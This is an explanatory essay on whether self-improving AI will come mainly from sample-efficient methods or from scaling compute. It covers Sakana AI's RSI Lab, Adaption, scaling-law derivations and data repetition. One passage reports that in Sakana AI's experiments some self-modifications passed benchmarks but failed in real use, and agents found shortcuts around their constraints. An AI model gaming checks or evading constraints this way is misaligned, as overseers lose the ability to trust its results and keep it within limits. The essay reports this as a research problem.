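# Sample efficiency versus brute-force compute as routes to self-improving AI

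## What are the two routes, and what counts as a sample?

Self-improving AI refers to systems that change their own code, learned parameters or training method to perform better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. They disagree about how to build such systems. Some want open-ended, adaptive methods that learn from few trials on modest hardware. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* turned this view into a company programme in 2026. Others expect self-improving systems to come from scaling up models, data and computing power, with methods largely unchanged.

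Most systems combine the two routes. A search that needs only 200 trials may use a language model that someone else trained on trillions of words to generate every trial, and teams that train very large models also look for cheaper ways to train them. The dispute is over which route will produce most of the further gains. Following it requires distinguishing how much experience a system needs from how much computation it needs.

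### How a language model learns

Nearly all these systems are built around a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes the standard training process in unusual detail. It starts with pretraining, which takes most of the compute. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The largest of the six models was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

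Reinforcement learning comes later. The model now attempts tasks, such as answering a question with the help of a search engine, and a checking program or a second model scores the result. One complete attempt is a rollout. The K2 Team had its largest model attempt each task between 8 and 128 times, depending on the subject, and compared every rollout with the others in its group:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

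Training then makes the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If 8 of 32 rollouts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the team discarded such groups.

### Three units under one word

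In pretraining, a sample is a training token. In reinforcement learning, it is usually a rollout. The K2 Team used 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per batch. Raising its tool-use model from 47.3% to 53.0% on the training tasks took 100 steps, or about 200,000 rollouts at 2,048 per step, not counting discarded ones. The number of rollouts alone is a poor guide to the compute used, because rollouts vary greatly in length. By the end of training, the average tool-use rollout was 18,300 tokens long and the average search rollout was 62,000. The model had generated only about 10,000 of those 62,000 tokens, and the rest was mostly text returned by the search tools.

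In evolutionary program search, a sample is instead one program that the search has tried. A language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and some of the scored programs go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. The model's weights stay fixed. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a record solution to a circle-packing problem after 150 samples, and contrasts this with earlier methods that needed thousands.

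What counts as a sample is a matter of convention. In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim up to five times better sample efficiency on 11 mathematical tasks, with a budget of 200 evaluated programs per run. Programs that crash count toward the budget, as do failed calls to the language model that writes the programs. But the method also calls a language model to label old programs, propose ideas that might explain the scores, and judge which ideas depend on one another, and those calls don't count. Counting this way makes sense when an evaluation means training a model or running a physical experiment, because the evaluation then uses most of the resources. It makes less sense for the paper's mathematical tasks, where all but one of the evaluators had a limit of 60 seconds.

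Sample efficiency means how few samples a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A claim about it is incomplete without the unit being counted. Sample counts of 150 and 15 trillion can both be correct, but they can't be compared because they use different units.

### Fewer samples, more compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, searching with or running a model. Compute efficiency is how little of it a method needs to reach a given level of performance. For the training of a language model there is a handy estimate:

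C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training must then work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 more. The estimate leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers and a term that grows with the length of the text in view. That term is small for short passages but can matter for a rollout of 60,000 tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that, on a fixed compute budget, parameters and training tokens trade off directly.

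D counts tokens processed, and that is easy to get wrong. A page that the model goes through twenty times is one page of data and twenty pages of compute. Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 500 million |
| Distinct tokens | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens processed | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

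Suppose that they perform equally well. Model B then needed a tenth of the text but ten times the compute, because it has five times the parameters and processed twice as many tokens. B is more sample-efficient, and A is more compute-efficient. Which one a developer should prefer depends on whether data or compute is running out. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training that lacks data from training that lacks compute for this reason. Once the natural text is used up, extra compute only allows more passes over the same tokens.

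Some real models resemble Model B. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They repeated the data, enlarged the models and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that the standard recipe, even with unlimited compute, would need 5.17 times as much text to predict held-out text equally well. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of unlimited size, but the finite runs already used a lot of compute. One of their models, with 300 million parameters and 16 passes over the data, takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations by the formula above. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training, 20 tokens per parameter, would pair the same text with a 10-million-parameter model and a single pass. That would take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly 500 times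 fewer, though the resulting model would be worse.

A method can also save compute without saving any data. Two of the models in *K2-Horizon* were pretrained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. One is dense, so it uses all 32.2 billion of its core parameters on every token. The other is sparse and sends each token through a small selection of its parts, so only 4.7 billion parameters are active at a time. Using the active parameters for N gives about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the dense model and 6.1 × 10²³ for the sparse one. The sparse model used about one-seventh of the compute and finished pretraining 1.2 to 3.7 points behind the dense model on four standard tests.

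Developers sometimes deliberately make the opposite trade to Model B's, using more samples to save compute later. A small model takes less compute to run, so a company that expects heavy use may train one on far more text than would be optimal for training alone.

### Open-endedness

Advocates of the sample-efficient route usually also want their systems to be open-ended, an idea older than language models. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) contrasts biological evolution, which has kept producing new forms for billions of years, with ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which run for perhaps a couple of days before settling on a solution or getting stuck. It attributes much of this difference to the objective. A search that keeps only what scores better will discard a precursor to wings, because the precursor does not yet improve the score. Their alternative, novelty search,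 favours candidates that behave differently from everything the search has produced so far. Starting with simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, novelty search produced significantly better walkers on average than a search that selected for walking.

Useful intermediates of this kind are called stepping stones. Kenneth Stanley's example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by clicking on whichever of 15 variants they found most interesting. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), Stanley was using the site in 2007 when an alien that another user had bred, and that did not look like a car, turned into a race car. In slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Stanley wrote that people who tried to breed one of the site's best pictures as a target failed, and that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product".

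The definition that most of the recent literature builds on is more formal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error about the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

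- Novelty: for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Someone who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television that shows random noise fails on novelty, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and has nothing left to discover. If somebody keeps switching it to new, unrelated kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because learning the earlier kinds doesn't help with the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft can be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which would not be surprised by them.

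AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, meets the definition: it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and experts who studied them improved their results against it. But it trained towards a fixed objective, winning at Go, contrary to Stanley's advice to stop aiming at objectives. The definition also puts no limit on the number of games or the amount of computing behind each new strategy, so an open-ended system can use a great deal of both. Hughes and colleagues call open-endedness and large pretrained models "orthogonal dimensions" and want to combine them, using the pretrained model to steer the search towards things that people care about.

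Open-endedness is also a matter of degree. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while, such as an agent in a simulated 3D world whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

### What a system can change about itself

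*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model's weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code. Editing the scaffold does not change the weights, and such edits are quick and easy to undo. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI built with the University of British Columbia, improves itself at the scaffold level. It keeps a lineage of coding agents that rewrite their own codebase.

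Changing the weights is slower and costs more, and it alters the model's behaviour everywhere at once. Typically the system generates its own rollouts, collects scores for them and trains on the result. At a deeper level, a system can change the training method itself. Ren and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1987 proposed that evolution should act on learning procedures as well as on the solutions they find. A recent example is DiscoPOP, a procedure for training models on preferences between answers, which a language model invented and wrote in a project by Sakana AI with Oxford and Cambridge.

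Self-improvement is a matter of degree. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require autonomy, meaning that no human annotates or corrects while the loop runs, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the last. They allow outside graders and teacher models, and they include methods that refine a model's answer without changing its weights. Ren and colleagues are stricter and require a lasting change, so notes discarded at the end of a task do not qualify. The stricter definition is the useful one here, because an improvement has to last if it is to help find the next one.

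The three levels also differ in the resources a single trial needs. A system can test a new prompt by running the agent on some tasks, but to test a new training method it has to train a model, so one evaluated program can contain an entire training run, with all its tokens.

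## Who argues for the efficient route, and on what evidence?

Two companies argue most openly for the efficient route. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, wants to build AI that improves itself on modest hardware. Adaption, in San Francisco, wants to make models much cheaper to adapt to new tasks. Both argue that the largest laboratories rely too heavily on scale.

### Sakana AI's argument from constraint

In 2026 Sakana AI founded the RSI Lab, a research group named after recursive self-improvement. In the lab's founding statement, Sakana AI promises "not the most compute-hungry self-improvement engine, but the most sample-efficient one". The engine's advances should build on one another within a national compute budget, far smaller than the budgets of the companies with the largest data centres. Sakana AI compares this plan with Japanese manufacturing, which it credits with achieving more with less by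 redesigning the factory floor.

Sakana AI argues for efficiency partly out of necessity. Japan has strong researchers and a lot of computing power by world standards, but far less than the hyperscalers, so a laboratory there can't win by outspending them. Sakana AI also claims that techniques developed under such limits are the most likely to spread to other countries. That is plausible, since more people can run a method that fits on a small cluster, but it doesn't mean the method will match what large clusters produce.

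The statement also switches between sample efficiency and compute efficiency. It describes the planned engine as sample-efficient, but a few paragraphs later it says Japan's position makes "compute-efficient self-improvement" a structural necessity. Scarce compute is a reason to want sample efficiency only when each sample takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, a laboratory short of processors may do better by training a small model on a lot of text.

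David Ha, the company's chief executive, has a favourite example of the value of constraints, described in a report on an October symposium (Sakana AI, 2026). About ten years ago, Ha was training simulated two-legged robots and made the search minimise the robot's size and energy use as well. It produced a small robot that walked like an insect. Without constraints, the search produced a gigantic robot with no brain that toppled over towards the goal. Ha concludes that an AI needs constraints before it will develop a brain. The experiment shows that constraints can rule out trivial solutions, but Ha limited the robot's body and energy use, not the number of trials or the compute used to find it.

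The RSI Lab's plan has four phases:

1. Agent-native models: Sakana AI builds models for acting in an environment from the outset, instead of adapting chatbots.
2. The AI Scientist: these models carry out research from idea to finished paper. An existing version of this system was the subject of a *Nature* article in March 2026.
3. Recursive self-improvement: agents write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on.
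4. Democratized AI: countries and institutions without large clusters build the systems that their own problems demand.

The plan depends on a loop between the first two phases, in which better models do better research and the research yields better models. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveys the field and finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but concludes that existing studies have not demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

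Sakana AI openly reports failures in its own experiments. Evolutionary loops drifted away from the cases they were meant for, some self-modifications passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and agents found shortcuts around their constraints. The company calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement and promises to publish negative results. The failures also bear on its promise of sample efficiency, because a system that accepts a change after a handful of trials has little evidence that the change is a real improvement, and the extra tests needed to catch a false improvement would increase the number of samples it uses.

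### The $1,300 contest win

The statement's most striking evidence is ALE-Agent, a system that beat 804 people to win a programming contest in a series run by the Japanese company AtCoder. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which describes a benchmark built from past contests, explains that the tasks are optimisation problems such as routing and scheduling. Finding the best possible answer would take too much computation, so contestants keep revising their programs to raise their scores. On December 14, 2025, they had four hours to write a program that planned purchases of apple-making machines, machines that make those machines, and so on up several levels.

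Sakana AI gives two conflicting explanations of the win in its RSI Lab statement. In the list of past projects, it credits "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a lot of compute to run models on the problem, together with a mechanism for learning from failed attempts. Later, it says the agent won by extracting lessons from its failures, "not by burning more inference".

The company's earlier report on the contest supports the first version. According to Sakana AI, the agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the four hours, or about one call every three seconds. The run cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees. Sakana AI presents the result as proof of what "scaling inference costs" can do with a well-designed agent. It also credits the learning mechanism and the domain knowledge that the developers supplied, but doesn't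 say which of the three contributed most. Sakana AI could find out by rerunning the contest with the same number of calls and the learning mechanism switched off.

Two experts commented on the win for Sakana AI. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. After reading the logs, Nochide still thought that people were better at reasoning about which purchase was most promising at each step. The agent's advantage was an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, highlighted an idea in the winning program, which could rebuild large parts of a plan at once and so escape plans that no small change would improve. Both can be right, since running many trials is one way to find such an idea.

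A laboratory would consider $1,300 very little money, so the win supports the claim that a small company can get impressive results on a small budget. But it is poor evidence of sample efficiency, because the agent needed thousands of model calls for a single problem. The $1,300 also leaves out what OpenAI and Google spent training the two models, except for whatever share the fees recover.

The win was also the agent's best result. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that it came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. Even after the win, Sakana AI put the agent's overall rating level with 66th place among active contestants. One of the company's next goals is to rely less on large numbers of model calls.

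### Building on other people's pretraining

Sakana AI's newest model also depends on a larger company. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) introduces a 30-billion-parameter model that Sakana built by further pretraining an Nvidia model and then doing its own post-training, the later stage that fits a model to particular uses. Averaged over 25 benchmarks, the result beat both Nvidia's own finished model of the same size and one with 120 billion parameters.

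The gains were largest in web research and in answering questions about long documents, both skills the company had focused on. The model improved little on questions it had to answer from memory. So good later training can make up for a fourfold difference in size on chosen tasks. But Nvidia had already done the pretraining, so the comparison can't show how well Sakana AI would do without it.

At the October symposium, Sakana AI announced that it would pretrain its own series of language models, provisionally called Sawara, and release a small one in spring 2027 if all goes well. A larger version will follow, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026). Ha says Japan needs pretraining, post-training and orchestration to be independent in AI. Orchestration is Ha's term for getting more out of the world's leading models by combining them with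 Sakana AI's own.

Sakana AI has also made a more modest case for efficiency that doesn't require scaling to fail. When it introduced its Frontier Intelligence Group in September, Sakana AI (2026) wrote that even if scale leads to human-level general intelligence, it would still want systems that learn with the data or energy efficiency of the human brain. It notes that biological intelligence learns continuously and needs far less data to generalise well.

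### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, who runs Adaption and was previously vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, has questioned scaling for years. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, traces her doubts to *The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 paper in which she argued that ideas in AI often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better because governments were starting to regulate models by the compute used to train them. She makes her fullest case in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, where she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

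Part of the argument concerns scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute. They work reasonably well for pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) but much less well for the tasks people care about. Mozilla Ventures' *Everything Intelligent Adapts*, written by an investor in Adaption, quotes Hooker's remark that talk of abilities emerging from nowhere "is another way of saying our scaling laws don't actually equip us" to foresee them.

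Independent research supports this. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report that some researchers find clean linear trends once they transform the measure of performance, while others find abilities that appear suddenly or get worse as models grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers fit them to small models. These findings make it riskier to plan a large training run from small ones. They don't show that large runs are ineffective, because most abilities may improve even if a laboratory can't forecast which ones.

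The other strand is that small models keep overtaking large ones. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach reports that Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, to show that these are not isolated cases. The best model under 13 billion parameters overtakes larger ones over time.

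The Llama and Falcon comparison is easy to misread as evidence that the smaller model learns from less. Build Fast with AI's *LLM Scaling Laws Explained* gives 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 8B. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which built Falcon, trained it on 3.5 trillion. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives the compute:

| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 180 billion |
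| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1,875 | 19 |
| Training compute (operations) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute and more than four times as much text. It is therefore more compute-efficient but, if a sample is a training token, less sample-efficient. It also needs only about 1/22 of Falcon's compute to generate each token.

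Falcon was trained on 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the rule of thumb for compute-efficient training, while Llama's ratio was nearly a hundred times higher. By that rule Llama's training was inefficient, yet it performed better with a fraction of the compute. Something else must have improved between Falcon's release in September 2023 and Llama's in April 2024, most likely data quality and training methods. That supports Hooker's view that parameter counts are a poor guide to performance. It doesn't show that size had stopped helping, because Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, scored well above the 8-billion-parameter model on Meta's own tests.

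### What Adaption has shown

Adaption raised $50 million in February 2026. Hooker described its programme to Kahn as three pillars:

- Adaptive data: the system generates or reshapes the data that it needs for a problem, instead of learning everything from one large fixed dataset.
- Adaptive intelligence: it spends more compute on hard problems and less on easy ones.
- Adaptive interfaces: it learns from the way people use it.

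Adaption is also investigating what it calls gradient-free learning. Ordinary training uses a gradient to determine how to adjust a model's weights. Adaption wants to leave the weights alone and change the model's behaviour as it answers. In one version, the system keeps a stock of adapters, small add-on models each trained on a small dataset, and picks one to suit the question. In another, it changes the probabilities the model uses to choose its next word.

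Adapters still need training, but far less than a whole model does. Hooker told Kahn that pretraining is the most expensive use of compute and that a unit of compute achieves much more when it is used for answering. But every query needs compute again, and the total cost can grow quickly. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why are AI bills exploding?* that by June Hooker was warning that companies were deploying large numbers of agents that don't learn, at soaring cost. A system that retained what it learned could avoid the expense of making the same discovery again.

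Adaption's main product so far is AutoScientist, which automates the choice of training data and training settings together. AI Engineer's *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), an account of a talk by Hooker, reports that AutoScientist outperformed the settings Adaption's research staff chose in internal evaluations across several model sizes. The win rates in the talk clustered just above 60% only because the system was allowed to stop there, and they rose further once Adaption removed that limit. The second pillar, choosing how much compute to spend on each question, was still future work.

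Few results come from outside the company. One user published an AutoScientist run on the model-hosting service FriendliAI. After five rounds of adaptation, the best version of the model beat the original in 52.56% of comparisons. Two equally good models would be expected to split the comparisons 50-50, and it takes about 1,500 comparisons for a gap of 2.56 points to be two standard errors from chance. The user supplied 1,002 real examples and the adapted dataset had 27,965, so the method saves human-made data by using compute to generate more.

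AI Engineer's *AI model training and adaptive data* gives Adaption's own figures for a larger pilot with AI Singapore, a national research programme: about 750,000 training samples in five Southeast Asian languages or regional variants within a month, and 56 hours of engineers' time saved. Together AI (2026), a business partner, repeats Adaption's figure of an 82% average rise in data quality. These numbers measure convenience and output. To support a claim about efficiency, Adaption would need to report how much data and compute its method and a standard one each use to reach the same performance.

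Other new companies are also interested in continual learning but may not share Hooker's views on compute. Kahn mentions Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a former leading researcher at Google DeepMind. It will concentrate on reinforcement learning, which can work without a vast library of human text but may still need an enormous number of attempts.

### The case for scale

The classic argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but progress levelled off. The breakthrough eventually came from search and learning, two general methods that could use more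 computation. Sutton attributed this to the steady fall in the price of computing. Building in knowledge helps a researcher with a fixed budget, but over a slightly longer period that budget buys far more computation, which favours methods that can use it.

Sutton's essay argues against relying on hand-built knowledge, not against evolutionary search or learning from experience. ALE-Agent's thousands of trials fit that argument rather well, though the essay suggests that the domain knowledge the agent's developers put in will matter less over time. Sutton also does not see today's language models as clear examples of the essay's lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that they learn by imitating human text, and expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

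Support for the lesson also came from Sakana AI's own symposium. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who became the company's chief scientific adviser in September 2026, described work from 1991 on ancestors of today's language models, which interested almost nobody at the time. According to Sakana AI's published account, he said that computing has since become ten times cheaper every five years, or about ten million times cheaper in all, and that this is why those techniques now run on people's phones. The techniques needed that compute as well as new ideas.

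The next piece of evidence came from language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was more than ten times larger than any neural network before it. Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people had expected diminishing or even negative returns from such a jump, but that the benefits continued. Even Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, which examines how inefficient scaling is, grants that it "has clearly worked".

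By September 2026 even Sakana AI called current systems "extraordinary" and credited them with insights into long-standing mathematical problems. These systems soon achieved more. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, open since the late 1970s. The efficient route has produced nothing comparable, unless one counts systems that call these companies' models.

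Such results show what heavily funded general models can do, but not how much of that performance comes from size, because the leading laboratories have also improved their methods and data, as Meta evidently did with Llama 3. Hooker accepts that frontier models remain large and, as AI Engineer reports, predicts only that frontier laboratories will not increase the size of their pretrained models another fourfold under the current architecture. Even if Hooker is right, they could keep scaling by training on more tokens, running more reinforcement learning or letting models work longer on each problem.

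## Can larger models make up for missing data?

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and pretraining compute grows fourfold. If laboratories run short of text first, the obvious use for the spare compute is to train a larger model. How much less text a larger model would need depends on how model size and data each affect loss.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

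L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. With the constants they published, the formula becomes:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited training data. The exponents set how fast each penalty shrinks. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by 18%.

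The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the formula's predictions. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size, using about the same training compute and more than four times as much text.

### How much text can size replace?

Start with a compute-optimal model, one that splits its training compute between size and tokens in the best way. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so making the model 1% larger leaves enough compute for about 1% fewer tokens. The extra size lowers the size penalty by about α percent, and the lost tokens raise the data penalty by about β percent. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

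α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, or 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 with the published constants. If the data penalty is 1 unit, the two penalties add up to 1.82.

Now let the model grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can rise from 1 to 1.82 units before the loss is any worse than it was. Since the data penalty varies as 1/D^0.28, the amount of text can fall by a factor of

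(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

So even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original text. This limit doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for a small training run and a huge one. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he puts the limit at about a tenfold reduction in data. He uses it to show that size alone can't close the gap between these models and human learners, which is far larger.

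The same calculation works for models of finite size:

| Model size, relative to compute-optimal | Reduction in text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 140 times |
| Infinite | 8.5 times | Infinite |

The first increases in model size save the most text for the least extra training compute. A model ten times larger needs little more than a quarter as much text and less than three times the training compute, though it takes ten times as much compute to run. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the original size takes another eightfold increase in training compute and saves only 18% of the remaining text.

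### What could move the limit

The published constants are not quite right. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and refitted the formula, getting 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. This lowers the limit from 8.5 to 7.1. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. The new constants also fit better with the Chinchilla team's other results. They imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the old ones imply about 70.

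A second reconstruction, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), also suggests that the two exponents are nearly equal. If so, the limit is 2^(1/β), which is about 7 if β is 0.36 and 12 if it is 0.28. The exact limit is uncertain, but the refits put it at around ten.

The starting model matters more. A small model trained on far more text than is compute-optimal, such as Llama 3 8B, has a large size penalty that a bigger model could remove. The published constants imply that an infinitely large model could match Llama 3 8B with about 55 times less text, and the refitted constants imply about 170 times less. These figures are rough because neither set of constants comes from Llama's training, but they show that the 8.5-fold limit applies only when the starting model is compute-optimal.

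The derivation also extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula worked badly for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and left them out of their main fit. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. An infinitely large model would have even fewer tokens per parameter.

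A different training method could change the constants, but not necessarily the limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The exponents are similar to Chinchilla's, so the limit is too, although the best split of compute uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data.

A method that lowered B could reduce the text needed without a larger model. With β at 0.28, halving B would cut the text needed for the same data penalty by a factor of 12, a greater saving than even an infinitely large model could achieve.

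The derivation also assumes that the model trains on each token only once, but a developer with spare compute can train on the same text again.

### Repeating the text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how well repeated text substitutes for new text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that used the same compute to make one pass over 178 billion tokens.

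Later passes are worth less. The team replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Training on the same text four times helps as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. Getting the most out of a small dataset also takes a great deal of compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, the best results came from models with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and passes. They used around 7,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass and reduced the loss by more than half.

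Extra passes can do harm, which this formula does not allow for. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text (overfitting). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is a constant times R × N/U, so it grows with extra passes and model size and shrinks with more distinct text.

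They tested their formula by training the models that it and other formulas gave. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

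Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs that repeated text with one-pass runs on the same text and on fresh text. A token seen a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. For half a billion distinct tokens, they predict that a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes will reach the lowest loss. Within the range they studied, any compute beyond that point makes the model worse.

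The order of repetition also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each chunk of text several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than going through the whole collection each time.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Chai and Xiong kept their training recipe fixed, but changing it can delay the point at which extra compute starts to hurt. The most important setting is weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, making it harder for the model to memorise the text. Techniques like this that prevent overfitting are called regularisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its standard value cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

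Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest models, trained on 200 million distinct tokens, was about 30 times the standard value. With this stronger weight decay, loss kept falling as the models grew, up to the largest they trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. That model did as well as their standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. They estimate that an infinitely large model would raise this figure only to 2.29 times.

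Averaging the predictions of several models, known as ensembling, saved more data. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well as the standard recipe did with 3.75 times as much text, though the extrapolated limit was 5.17 times. Kim and colleagues suggest that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful patterns in the text, while models trained separately learn different ones.

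The single model made eight passes over the text, which takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the ensemble's members followed the team's usual rule and made 16 passes each, the ensemble used ten times as much compute to raise the saving from about twofold to less than fourfold.

These savings can't be compared directly with the limit of 8.5, because Kim and colleagues measured them against a standard recipe that already repeated the text and used a well-chosen model size. They expect the savings to persist with more text, but their experiments went no higher than 1.6 billion tokens.

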